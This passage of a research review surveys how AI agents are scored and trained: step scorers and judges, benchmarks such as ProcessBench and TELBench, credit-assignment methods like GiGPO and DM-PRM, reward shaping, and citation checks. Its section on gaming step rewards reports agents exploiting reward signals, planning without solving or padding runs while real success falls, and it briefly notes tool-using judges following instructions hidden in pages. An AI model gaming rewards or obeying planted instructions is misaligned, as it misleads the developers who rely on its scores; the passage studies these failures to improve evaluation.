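Imperfect step labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had models pick the best of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a web research benchmark. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, its picks were right 56.6% of the time. This rose to 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the gain amounts to four tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain was one task.

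Agreement figures can hide the fact that a scorer flags too much. Mohammadi tests for this by planting one fault in a correct run from the simulated support desk and comparing the judge's verdicts on the faulty run and the clean original. The difference between the two flag rates measures how well the judge tells them apart. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge instructed to check every step caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged and raised no false alarms.

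The judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs contained a fault, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong. The judge also missed most faults in the reply itself, catching an invented promise to the customer in only 9 of 50 cases.

### Trained scorers and prompted models

A developer who needs a step scorer can train one or prompt a general model. *ProcessBench* gave early evidence in favour of prompting. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. At least three experts had to agree on the position of the first error, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts could not agree. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracies on faulty and on correct solutions, so a scorer that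 flags every solution as faulty gets zero.

The publicly available process reward models averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, scored 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Some trained scorers did well on easy problems but much worse on hard ones. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest set, while GPT-4o fell from 79.2 to 53.5.

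Zheng and colleagues blame the practice of labelling steps by rollouts, which treats a right answer as evidence that the earlier steps were right. This assumption nearly always holds on grade-school problems, where only 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, but on the hardest set 51.8% did.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 19.9 with a prompt to 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues trained it on the human step labels of PRM800K. The best prompted models were also much larger, so their results don't show that training is useless.

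*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that call tools. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, so random guessing scores 50%. In one case, the user wants some files copied into a backup folder. The wrong action passes file paths to the copy command, which looks natural, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder. The correct action changes folder first.

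The cases come from four existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained the ToolPRM scorers, which are versions of Qwen3-4B, on cases from two of the benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox, and held out other cases for the test.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
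| Web-Shepherd, trained on web tasks | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM, supervised training | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The older finding holds for scorers used outside their field. Web-Shepherd, which did well on web pages, is at chance here, and three scorers trained on mathematics averaged between 50.8% and 52.8%. When Li and colleagues used the scorers to choose among eight attempts, those below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

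Training on tool use gave the highest average, but only because of BFCL. On the other three sources, Claude-4.5-haiku averages 84.8 and the best ToolPRM 76.0. On BFCL, the strong prompted models preferred the wrong action more often than the right one. This is strange, because GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku were two of the three models whose votes helped decide which test cases to keep, so one would expect them to agree with the labels. Perhaps these cases depend on restrictions that are easy to overlook, like the one on the copy command, or perhaps some of the labels are wrong. People agreed with 96% of a random sample of 100 verified cases, but that is weak evidence about any one source.

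The results on GTA and ToolTalk are more informative because neither supplied training data. The untrained Qwen3-4B averages 64.9 on them. Supervised training, in which the model imitates the correct choices, lowered this to 51.6. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct choice it reaches by its own reasoning, raised it to 79.0. In this one experiment with one base model, a trained scorer carried over to new tools, and the training method may matter as much as the data. Fan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. Training on 800 of their trajectories raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%, but this is a weaker test of transfer because those 200 came from the same four task collections.

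### Locating errors in long research runs

Research agents are difficult to score because much of what they do looks like a mistake but isn't, such as following bad leads, running searches that find nothing and considering candidates they later drop. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, TELBench, from 1,000 of the 2,790 research trajectories they had annotated in spans, selecting ones with verifiable errors. A scorer receives the question and the text of the spans (about 12 per trajectory) and must identify the spans that contain errors.

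Their method, DRIFT, follows the agent's claims instead of judging each span separately. It has three main stages:

1. A model reads the whole trajectory and writes a ledger of claims. For each one it records where the agent introduced the claim, where the claim first affected the course of the run, which later spans relied on it, and whether it was still tentative or had become settled.
2. A second pass looks in the trajectory for evidence and grades the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Support is weak if, for instance, the agent saw only a search snippet and never opened the page.
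3. A final pass traces where the agent used the badly supported claims. It marks a span as an error only if the agent committed to such a claim there, built on it or put it in the answer.

Suppose the bridge agent reads the encyclopedia entry for Ada Lorne the painter, takes 1902 as the engineer's year of birth and answers 29. The ledger would contain the claim "the designer was born in 1902". The support check would find no link between the painter and the bridge, and the trace would lead from the span where the agent accepted the date to the span where it answered. If the agent had read the same entry without using the date, the claim would have stayed tentative and DRIFT would have marked nothing.

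Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a single reading of the trajectory by the same model, and with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which they adapted as auditors. F1 combines the share of marked spans that are real errors with the share of real errors that the scorer marks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1, single reading | F1, Claude Code | F1, DRIFT | First error found, single reading | First error found, DRIFT |
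|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 37.7 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 29.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT raised F1 by 17 to 33 points, with the claim ledger contributing the most. Putting the model inside a general-purpose agent helped much less and sometimes hurt. With Codex, DeepSeek's F1 fell to 12.1. Some of DRIFT's advantage may come from how closely it matches the annotation rules, which also involve tracing a mistake through later spans.

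Finding the first error remains hard. DRIFT correctly identifies it in a fifth to a quarter of TELBench runs, and in only 7% to 12% of the 400 hardest. The higher figure of 65.8% on AgentProcessBench is not directly comparable, because that benchmark includes error-free runs, which a scorer gets right by marking no errors. Every TELBench run contains an error, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often DRIFT would wrongly flag an error-free run, the failure that made Mohammadi's smaller judge useless.

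### The pull of a right answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, investigated why capable models accept bad steps. They took mathematical problems with correct worked solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer, by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or substituting a circular argument. Models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

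All nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right (at least 90.5%) or both wrong (at least 97.4%). All scored lower when the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right. On these cases, GPT-5 scored 51.6% and the older o1 scored 25.2%. Newer models did better, but the best, Claude Fable 5, reached only 83.4%.

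One circular solution answers a problem in which a man has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and simply asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which does not appear in it.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of their problems and judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, a much smaller gap than the models showed. But the people saw only grade-school problems, whereas the models also graded harder ones, on which they did worse. The models caught most circular arguments, but all of them did badly on missing steps. People did badly on these too, scoring close to chance. The instructions told graders to penalise a missing step, but a reader who can fill the gap may not notice it, and many teachers would let it pass.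 Some of the measured failure is therefore leniency about gaps in otherwise correct arguments.

The proposed cause is an "answer confirmation bias". A model trained to solve problems works out the answer for itself, sees that the solution agrees, and then overlooks or excuses the faulty steps. Three kinds of evidence support this:

- **Written reasoning.** Models often solved the problem first and compared answers. On flawed solutions with right answers they missed the flaw or invented a justification for it, and they largely stopped inventing justifications when the answer was wrong. Another model sorted these texts into categories, and its labels agreed with a manual check only 74% of the time.
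- **Internal activity.** Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal state whether it represented a solution as valid. In the open model GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on cases the model had graded correctly. On flawed solutions that fooled the model, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid began near 50% and climbed above 80% as the model reasoned towards its verdict.
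- **Intervention.** They replaced the internal signal of the right answer with that of a wrong one, leaving the reasoning steps alone. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

The intervention shows that the answer affects the verdict, but that alone is not a flaw, because a careful grader should also reject a solution whose answer is wrong. The drift in the probe's readings is better evidence of bias, because it shows the model moving towards accepting a solution while it is supposed to be checking it. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers causes this behaviour, but they did not test this. Process reward models failed on the same solutions in similar ways.

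The experiments cover only mathematics. If the bias extends to agents, it would affect the cases where a process score is most needed. For example, a judge that works out that the designer was 42 might pass the run in which the agent supplied 1889 from memory.

### Judges with tools

Some researchers attribute judges' failures to incomplete evidence. A trajectory may not record whether a file exists or what a web page now contains, so a judge that reads only text has to guess. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason for judges that act as agents, fetching documents, running code and inspecting the environment before they decide.

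The argument is sound for facts that the judge can't see, but the direct evidence is weak. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that writes a checklist, searches the agent's log for proof of each item and can use the web, files and a code interpreter. On 42 GAIA tasks it agreed with human verdicts 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o without tools, a difference of two tasks. On 38 programming tasks the figures were 73.7% and 63.2%, but the agent had succeeded on 28 of them, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored 73.7%. GPT-4o also received only the final output, not the log, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of tools from the benefit of reading the log.

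In one of its mistakes, the new judge passed a wrong answer to a question about an author's first paper because it took the agent's log as proof. Bhonsle and colleagues conclude that a judge has to do the task itself to validate an answer. That would catch wrong answers like this one, but Sun and colleagues blame the same habit for letting bad reasoning through when the answer is right. A judge could avoid this conflict by using its tools to check individual claims, for instance by opening the museum page to see whether it gives 1889, and leaving the final answer out of the check.

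You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on three shared benchmarks and found "no uniform agentic advantage". On RM-Bench, one agentic judge that runs code scored 83.7, against 73.9 for the best ordinary model, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three ordinary models. On JudgeBench, an ordinary model came first by one point. On these benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two fixed responses, so it has little reason to look for missing evidence. The judges were also built on different base models. The results count against the idea that tools improve judgement in general, but they don't settle whether tools help when the decisive fact is missing from the record.

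Tools also add ways for a judge to fail. It may search for the wrong thing, misread the results or follow instructions hidden in a page it opens, and every extra check takes time and money. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, uses a judge built on GPT-5.5 that opens the agent's files, views its images and rereads suspicious passages in the trajectory, but a co-author still spot-checked every verdict.

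## Does rewarding steps produce better agents?

Developers can use step scores as rewards in training, so that an agent learns to repeat the steps that scored well. Rewarding only the outcome is simpler, but one reward at the end of a long run gives little indication of which steps led to it, a problem known as credit assignment. In the bridge run that ended in "38", a reward of zero discourages opening the right biography as much as misreading the date.

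The problem grows with the length of the run. Zhang (2026) surveys 56 credit-assignment methods in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and puts typical agent runs at 10 to 100 turns or more. A wrong tool call at turn 3 can therefore cause dozens of later, correct actions to receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference in expected reward between the step the agent took and a stated alternative, starting from the same situation and continuing in the same way. Logs of past runs may not reveal this difference. Suppose an agent chooses between a city archive and a museum site based on a status message that the log omits, and succeeds every time. The archive might always work while the museum site is down half the time, or the reverse. The log looks the same in both cases, but choosing the archive over the museum site raises the chance of success by 50 percentage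 points in the first case and lowers it by 50 points in the second. Scores from judges and process reward models are therefore only a proxy for credit unless someone has checked them by restarting runs from the same situation.

### From comparing runs to comparing steps

Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt i receives an advantage based on its reward Rᵢ:

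Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four attempts at the bridge task succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every step of the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and every step of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt's steps more likely and the other attempts' steps less likely. If the successful attempt included a visit to the travel blog, training reinforces that visit too. Such errors partly cancel over many groups, since useless visits also occur in failed attempts, but this takes many runs. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about the task.

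*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between steps. Its method, GiGPO, finds moments in a group of attempts when the agent was in exactly the same situation, such as the same page of search results. It then compares the agent's actions there by how well each attempt turned out, giving less weight to results that took longer to arrive.

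Suppose success brings a reward of 1, which is multiplied by 0.95 for each further step needed to reach it. In one WebShop attempt, the agent opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it moves from the same results page to the next page and never finds the product. The discounted rewards are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for moving on. Subtracting their mean of 0.60 gives step advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is sensible, although opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. GiGPO adds each step advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt, and some versions first divide the step advantage by the standard deviation.

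Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and more than 9% on WebShop, with the same number of attempts. However, the step comparison adds nothing when a situation occurs only once. Situations often recur in a game with a few rooms, but rarely in open-ended research, where two agents seldom see the same pages.

### Training the agent and its critic together

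GiGPO reads its step scores off the current batch of attempts. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains a model to predict them. The method is another AgentPRM, separate from Xi and colleagues' scorer of the same name, and it repeats three stages:

1. The agent attempts many tasks. For each action in each situation, the method averages the discounted final rewards of all attempts that passed through it.
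2. The scorer learns to predict these averages, which are estimates of step value.
3. The agent learns to choose actions that the scorer rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous behaviour.

This is an actor-critic design, with the agent as the actor and the scorer as the critic. The penalty and the repetition are necessary because the critic learned only from the previous agent's runs, so its ratings become unreliable as the agent changes.

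Choudhury started with Llama3.2-3B, a small open model that solved 64.9% of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks after learning from example runs. Its success rate rose to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after the first, second and third rounds of training. The final agent reached 91.0% when it proposed 16 actions at each turn and the critic chose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that was not trained on ALFWorld, solved 76.1%.

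These results show the loop works, but they don't show step rewards are better than outcome rewards, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on outcomes alone. The critic also accounts for only part of what the agent learned. In the first round, Choudhury kept the same critic and starting agent but drew half the training situations from an expert's runs, and the peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to try different strategies during training raised it to 84%.

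A second method, InversePRM, needs no outcome rewards. It learns from an expert's runs by training a critic to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The critic classifies each step by the difference between the value of that step and the discounted value of the next one. The agent then trains against the critic as before. After two rounds it solved 86.6% of the tasks, compared with 91.0% for the expert. An agent trained only to imitate the same 10,000 expert runs solved 63.4%, probably because it had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The method still needs a competent expert, and the one used here had learned from GPT-4o's feedback.

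### Asking another model about each step

Critics and group comparisons derive their scores from outcomes, so they provide little information when every attempt fails. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, found that groups with no successes were common early in training. All eight attempts failed in 9 of the first 16 ALFWorld groups and in 14 of the first 16 WebShop groups.

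Their method, DM-PRM, gets step scores from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The team used it without further training. For each step k, it reads the log and estimates the probability pₖ that the step made progress towards the goal. The step's credit is

cₖ = (pₖ − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.2, a step with a score of 0.45 gets +1.5 and a step with a score of 0.05 gets −0.5. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to the advantage from the outcome.

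The choice of average affected what the agent learned. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product on WebShop, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching scored 0.46. When the researchers compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to avoid buying, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 of 128 attempts within three training iterations. When they compared each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases, the agent no longer learned to avoid buying.

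The table gives success rates in percent for agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. GraphGPO is related to GiGPO and arranges the situations from a group of attempts in a graph.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
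| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but on WebShop the gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the WebShop test goals also appeared in training. On a separate set of new goals, the credit still raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each.

The paper calls its scorer "zero-shot" because it is used without training, but the scorer's questions are tailored to each task. The ALFWorld question describes good play, such as going to a place the agent has not searched yet or picking up an object the task needs. The researchers also chose the WebShop wording from four candidates by testing them on scripted runs. DM-PRM therefore replaces step labels with a written description of useful steps, which takes much less work but still requires someone to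 understand the task.

A single score per step can also hide that the step was good in one way and bad in another. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but loses track of another that it has already seen, so the same step makes progress and misuses information. ProCAP has a judge model label each step on three separate questions, then combines the labels by fixed rules.

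| Question | Best label | Middle label | Worst label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress: did the step add something lasting? | +0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Adaptation: did it use what the run had already revealed? | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Compliance: did it respect the task's requirements? | ceiling of 1 | ceiling of −0.2 | ceiling of −0.9 |

The method adds the highest positive value to the lowest negative one, so the playlist step gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Compliance then caps this value, so a step that breaks a core requirement, such as issuing the unchecked refund, gets −0.9 however much progress it makes. Simple programs also cap it at −0.1 for an execution error and −0.5 for repeating a failed action unchanged. Finally, ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

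Zhong and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and averaged their results over three sets of office, programming and app-based tasks. ProCAP scored 50.4 with the smaller model, compared with 46.3 for GRPO, and 65.1 with the larger one, compared with 55.2 for GRPO. ProCAP also had the highest score on one task set that was not used in training.

The smaller model's gain depends on which steps the judge is shown. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 51.5% of tasks with ProCAP and 49.4% with GRPO. ProCAP's figure fell to 49.7% when the researchers also showed the judge the five steps after the one it was labelling. The judge's labels agreed with reference labels from another AI on only 74.2% of sampled steps.

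### Rewards for using evidence

Making progress on a task is different from using evidence well. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reward good use of evidence in agents that search medical literature to answer exam questions. They worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. An automatic procedure then merged or removed weak criteria, leaving 15.

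A judge model applies only the criteria relevant to each step. For example, it checks whether the agent is looking for the right evidence when it searches, and whether it reviewed its conclusion when it answers. Training compares each step's score with the scores of steps taken in similar situations, much as GiGPO does, and adds the result to the outcome advantage.

The experiment also isolates the effect of scoring individual steps, because some agents instead received one rubric score for the whole run. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven medical benchmarks. The last two columns are for agents that first imitated successful runs by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

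| Reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 1.7B model after imitation | 4B model after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Outcome plus rubric score for the run | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome plus rubric score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Rewarding the whole run with a single score barely helped and sometimes hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit, such as when an early search loses points because the agent later failed to review its answer. Scoring each step helped in all four settings, but the gains after imitation training were only 1.1 and 2.1 points. Without imitation training, more than half of the 4B model's gain came from one medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%.

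The agents also met more of the evidence criteria, which is less surprising because training rewarded those criteria. The researchers warn that a model may learn to satisfy a rubric while still making unsupported claims.

*DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward at the end of the run and improves the criteria behind it. It builds the criteria from evidence, whereas other pipelines start from a question and ask a model what a good report should contain. It takes a topic, splits it repeatedly into narrower questions and keeps only those for which it finds supporting documents. The narrowest questions become the criteria, and a model then writes a research task that asks for the information they cover. For the Kessel Bridge, the criteria might include separate questions about the designer and the opening date, each linked to a passage that answers it.

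In DeepRubric, the rubric makes up half of the reward, and the rest covers citations, format and use of the search tools. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 68.3 on three research benchmarks. That is practically the same as the 68.2 of DR Tulu, a comparable agent whose developers derived criteria from the question and from searches during training. Reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours for DeepRubric and about 9,700 for DR Tulu. The number of attempts is a fairer comparison, because GPU-hours also depend on the hardware and the speed of the search tools. DeepRubric used 71,680 attempts and DR Tulu used 486,400.

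In shorter training runs on identical tasks, the average score was 67.1 with evidence-tree criteria and 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone. Much of that gap came from a second model's revisions, without which the tree's score was 65.6. The results were clearer when Zhu and colleagues tested the criteria directly, by planting three to five false facts in each of 750 reports and checking whether the original still scored higher. It failed to do so in 46 cases with the tree's criteria and in 99 with criteria based on the question and a search. Reliable criteria can evidently save a lot of training even if they are never used to score individual steps.

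### How agents game step rewards

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards for verifiably correct answers, and in early 2025 it listed process reward models, which score intermediate steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why these step rewards fail. Standard reinforcement learning judges a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it. When the researchers trained models on mathematics this way, with a scorer based on human step labels, training collapsed almost immediately. The scorer gave high marks to the opening steps, in which the model planned its solution, and lower marks to faulty calculations, so the models learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

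They fix this by applying the minimum rule in training and judging each step by the lowest score from that point on, so good planning no longer makes up for a bad calculation. Step rewards then matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined step rewards with correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. Training with outcome rewards could also fail, collapsing within five updates when the answer checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive answers.

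Agents show the same behaviour. In one of Choudhury's ALFWorld runs, the critic's rating kept rising while the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Training several critics on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their ratings rose together. Fan and colleagues replaced their decision model with a simple rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent then looked around and checked its inventory more often. After 60 iterations it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO.

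*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to game than outcome reward models. That may be true if a trained model also judges the outcome, but it is less plausible when a program checks the outcome against the environment's actual state, as in ALFWorld.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose a right answer to the bridge question earns 1, and a judge adds 0.1 for every plausible step. The agent then has an incentive to pad its run with extra steps. The table compares this bonus with a second kind.

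| Run | Steps | Total with fixed bonus | Total with cancelling bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the museum and archive pages, answers 42 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Does the same with ten needless page visits | 13 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Makes fourteen needless page visits, answers wrongly | 15 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

With the fixed bonus, the padded success earns most, and even the long failure beats the direct success. The second bonus avoids this. It is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns

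F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that training applies to later rewards. In the table γ is 1 and the potential is the estimated probability of success: 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after the museum page, 0.9 after the archive page and 0 once the run is over. The direct run therefore earns bonuses of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.4. A needless visit leaves the potential unchanged and earns nothing. If an agent moves to a better position and back again, the gain and the loss cancel.

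The discounted bonuses of a run with T steps add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every run of the task. The bonuses therefore can't change which way of acting is best, but they can help the agent learn it faster by giving it a signal before the run ends.

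This guarantee holds only if the potential depends solely on the situation and stays fixed, so a bonus for a type of action, such as opening a source, doesn't qualify. Every run must also end at the same potential. Without the final −0.9, an agent could reach the promising position after the archive page, give a wrong answer and still keep 0.5. Finally, training must add up the bonuses over the whole run, with the same discount as the outcome.

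*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls process reward models a direct application of this theory, but most of the methods above don't meet its conditions. DM-PRM credits each step only with its own score, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this can change what the agent learns. Choudhury's "process reward shaping" mixes the critic's values with the advantage an action would have for a reference agent. This made training more stable, but it can favour actions that suit the reference agent over those that suit the agent being trained.

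Bonuses that meet the conditions leave the best way of acting unchanged, so they also preserve any fault in the outcome reward. An agent that supplies 1889 from memory and answers 42 still gets full marks, and no potential can make the properly sourced run score higher. A developer who wants agents to prefer evidence must either make it a requirement for success or use bonuses that don't cancel, as FaithMed does, and watch for agents gaming them.

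### Step rewards and outcome rewards at equal compute

GiGPO offers the cleanest comparison with outcome rewards because it improves on GRPO with the same attempts and memory, and adds less than 0.002% to the training time. On three pairs of ALFWorld training runs, DM-PRM finished 8% to 14% sooner than GRPO, including the time spent on scoring, because its agents learned to complete tasks in fewer steps. The scoring cost about $19 per run, and the GPU time doesn't include the computing done by the scorer's provider.

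FaithMed and ProCAP use the same number of attempts and updates as GRPO, but more total compute. ProCAP's judge has 27 billion parameters, three to seven times as many as the agents it trains, and it reads every step. With the same compute, an agent trained only on outcomes could make more attempts at each task, which would reduce the number of groups in which all attempts fail. Neither paper reports a comparison at equal compute, so part of the advantage may come from the extra compute.

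Some step rewards work less well than rewarding outcomes alone. Zhong and colleagues tested two alternatives to ProCAP. G2PO, which compares attempts that pass through the same situation, scored 5.8 points below GRPO with one model and 1.5 below it with the other. These tasks are more open-ended than ALFWorld, and shared situations are probably rarer. TRIAGE, which has a judge assign each step a single role such as "exploration" or "regression", scored 1.8 points below GRPO with the smaller model and 4.5 above it with the larger one.

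Step rewards seem to help most when a weak agent faces long tasks and outcomes provide little information, as when most groups of attempts contain no success. They help less when the agent has already imitated good runs or when the training method already compares steps. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where a program could check every answer, step rewards alone sped up learning but did not improve accuracy. The largest agent in any of these comparisons has 9 billion parameters. A much stronger agent would succeed often enough on the same tasks for outcomes to be informative, so step rewards would probably help it less. But its developers would also train it on harder tasks, where most attempts might fail again.

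## How is an answer checked against the evidence the agent cited and saw?

When the bridge agent supplies 1889 from memory, the user has no source to verify the age against. Grounding checks compare an agent's claims with its evidence, either the sources it cited or everything it saw during the run. Citations are easier to check because the evaluator needs only the answer and the cited pages.

### Testing claims against their citations

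An evaluator splits the answer into single claims, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported ones. For example, "Ada Lorne, born in 1889, was 42 when the Kessel Bridge opened in 1931" contains a birth year, an opening year and an age. A person or a judge model then checks whether the cited passage entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard behind these checks, "attributable to identified sources". A claim s meets it if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage the system cites. The reader may do some reasoning. For example, a passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. In the same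 way, the archive and museum pages together support "42".

A claim has to make sense by itself before anyone can test it. Rashkin and colleagues reject "He was 25 years old", because "he" could be anyone, and "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't say when. For the same reason, an evaluator would expand the answer "42" into "Ada Lorne, the designer of the Kessel Bridge, was 42 when the bridge opened".

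A claim can be attributable to its source and still be false. If the museum page misprints Lorne's birth year as 1898, the claim that Lorne was born in 1898 is attributable to that page but false. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures. NIST's prototype includes one such measure among the three checks it runs on every citation in a research report. It checks whether the source supports the claim, whether the report conveys the source's full message, to catch cherry-picking, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. A travel blog might support a claim about Lorne's date of birth and still fail the last check.

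Suppose the bridge agent writes a short report with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited pages | Do they fully support the claim? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorne designed the bridge. | Archive, travel blog | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The bridge opened on 14 June 1931. | Archive | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Lorne was born on 3 March 1889. | Encyclopedia | No, the entry is about the painter | 0 of 1 |
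| Lorne was 42 when the bridge opened. | Archive | No, it lacks the date of birth | 1 of 1 |

Citation recall is the share of claims that their own citations fully support, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim at least in part, here 4 of 5, or 80%. All four claims are true. Citing the museum biography for the last two and dropping the encyclopedia entry would raise both scores to 100%.

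Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. An agent that attached all four pages it found to every claim would get full recall, but only 7 of its 16 citations would help, so its precision would be 44%. An agent whose only citation was the archive page for the opening date would get full precision but a recall of 25%.

### What search assistants leave uncited

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, split answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into claims and looked for pages that entailed each one. They studied conversations that 613 users had donated, and also sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies. The claims fell into four groups:

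- Between 30% and 46% had support in the citation immediately after them.
- Others had support only in a citation elsewhere in the same answer.
- On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the assistant had retrieved but never cited.
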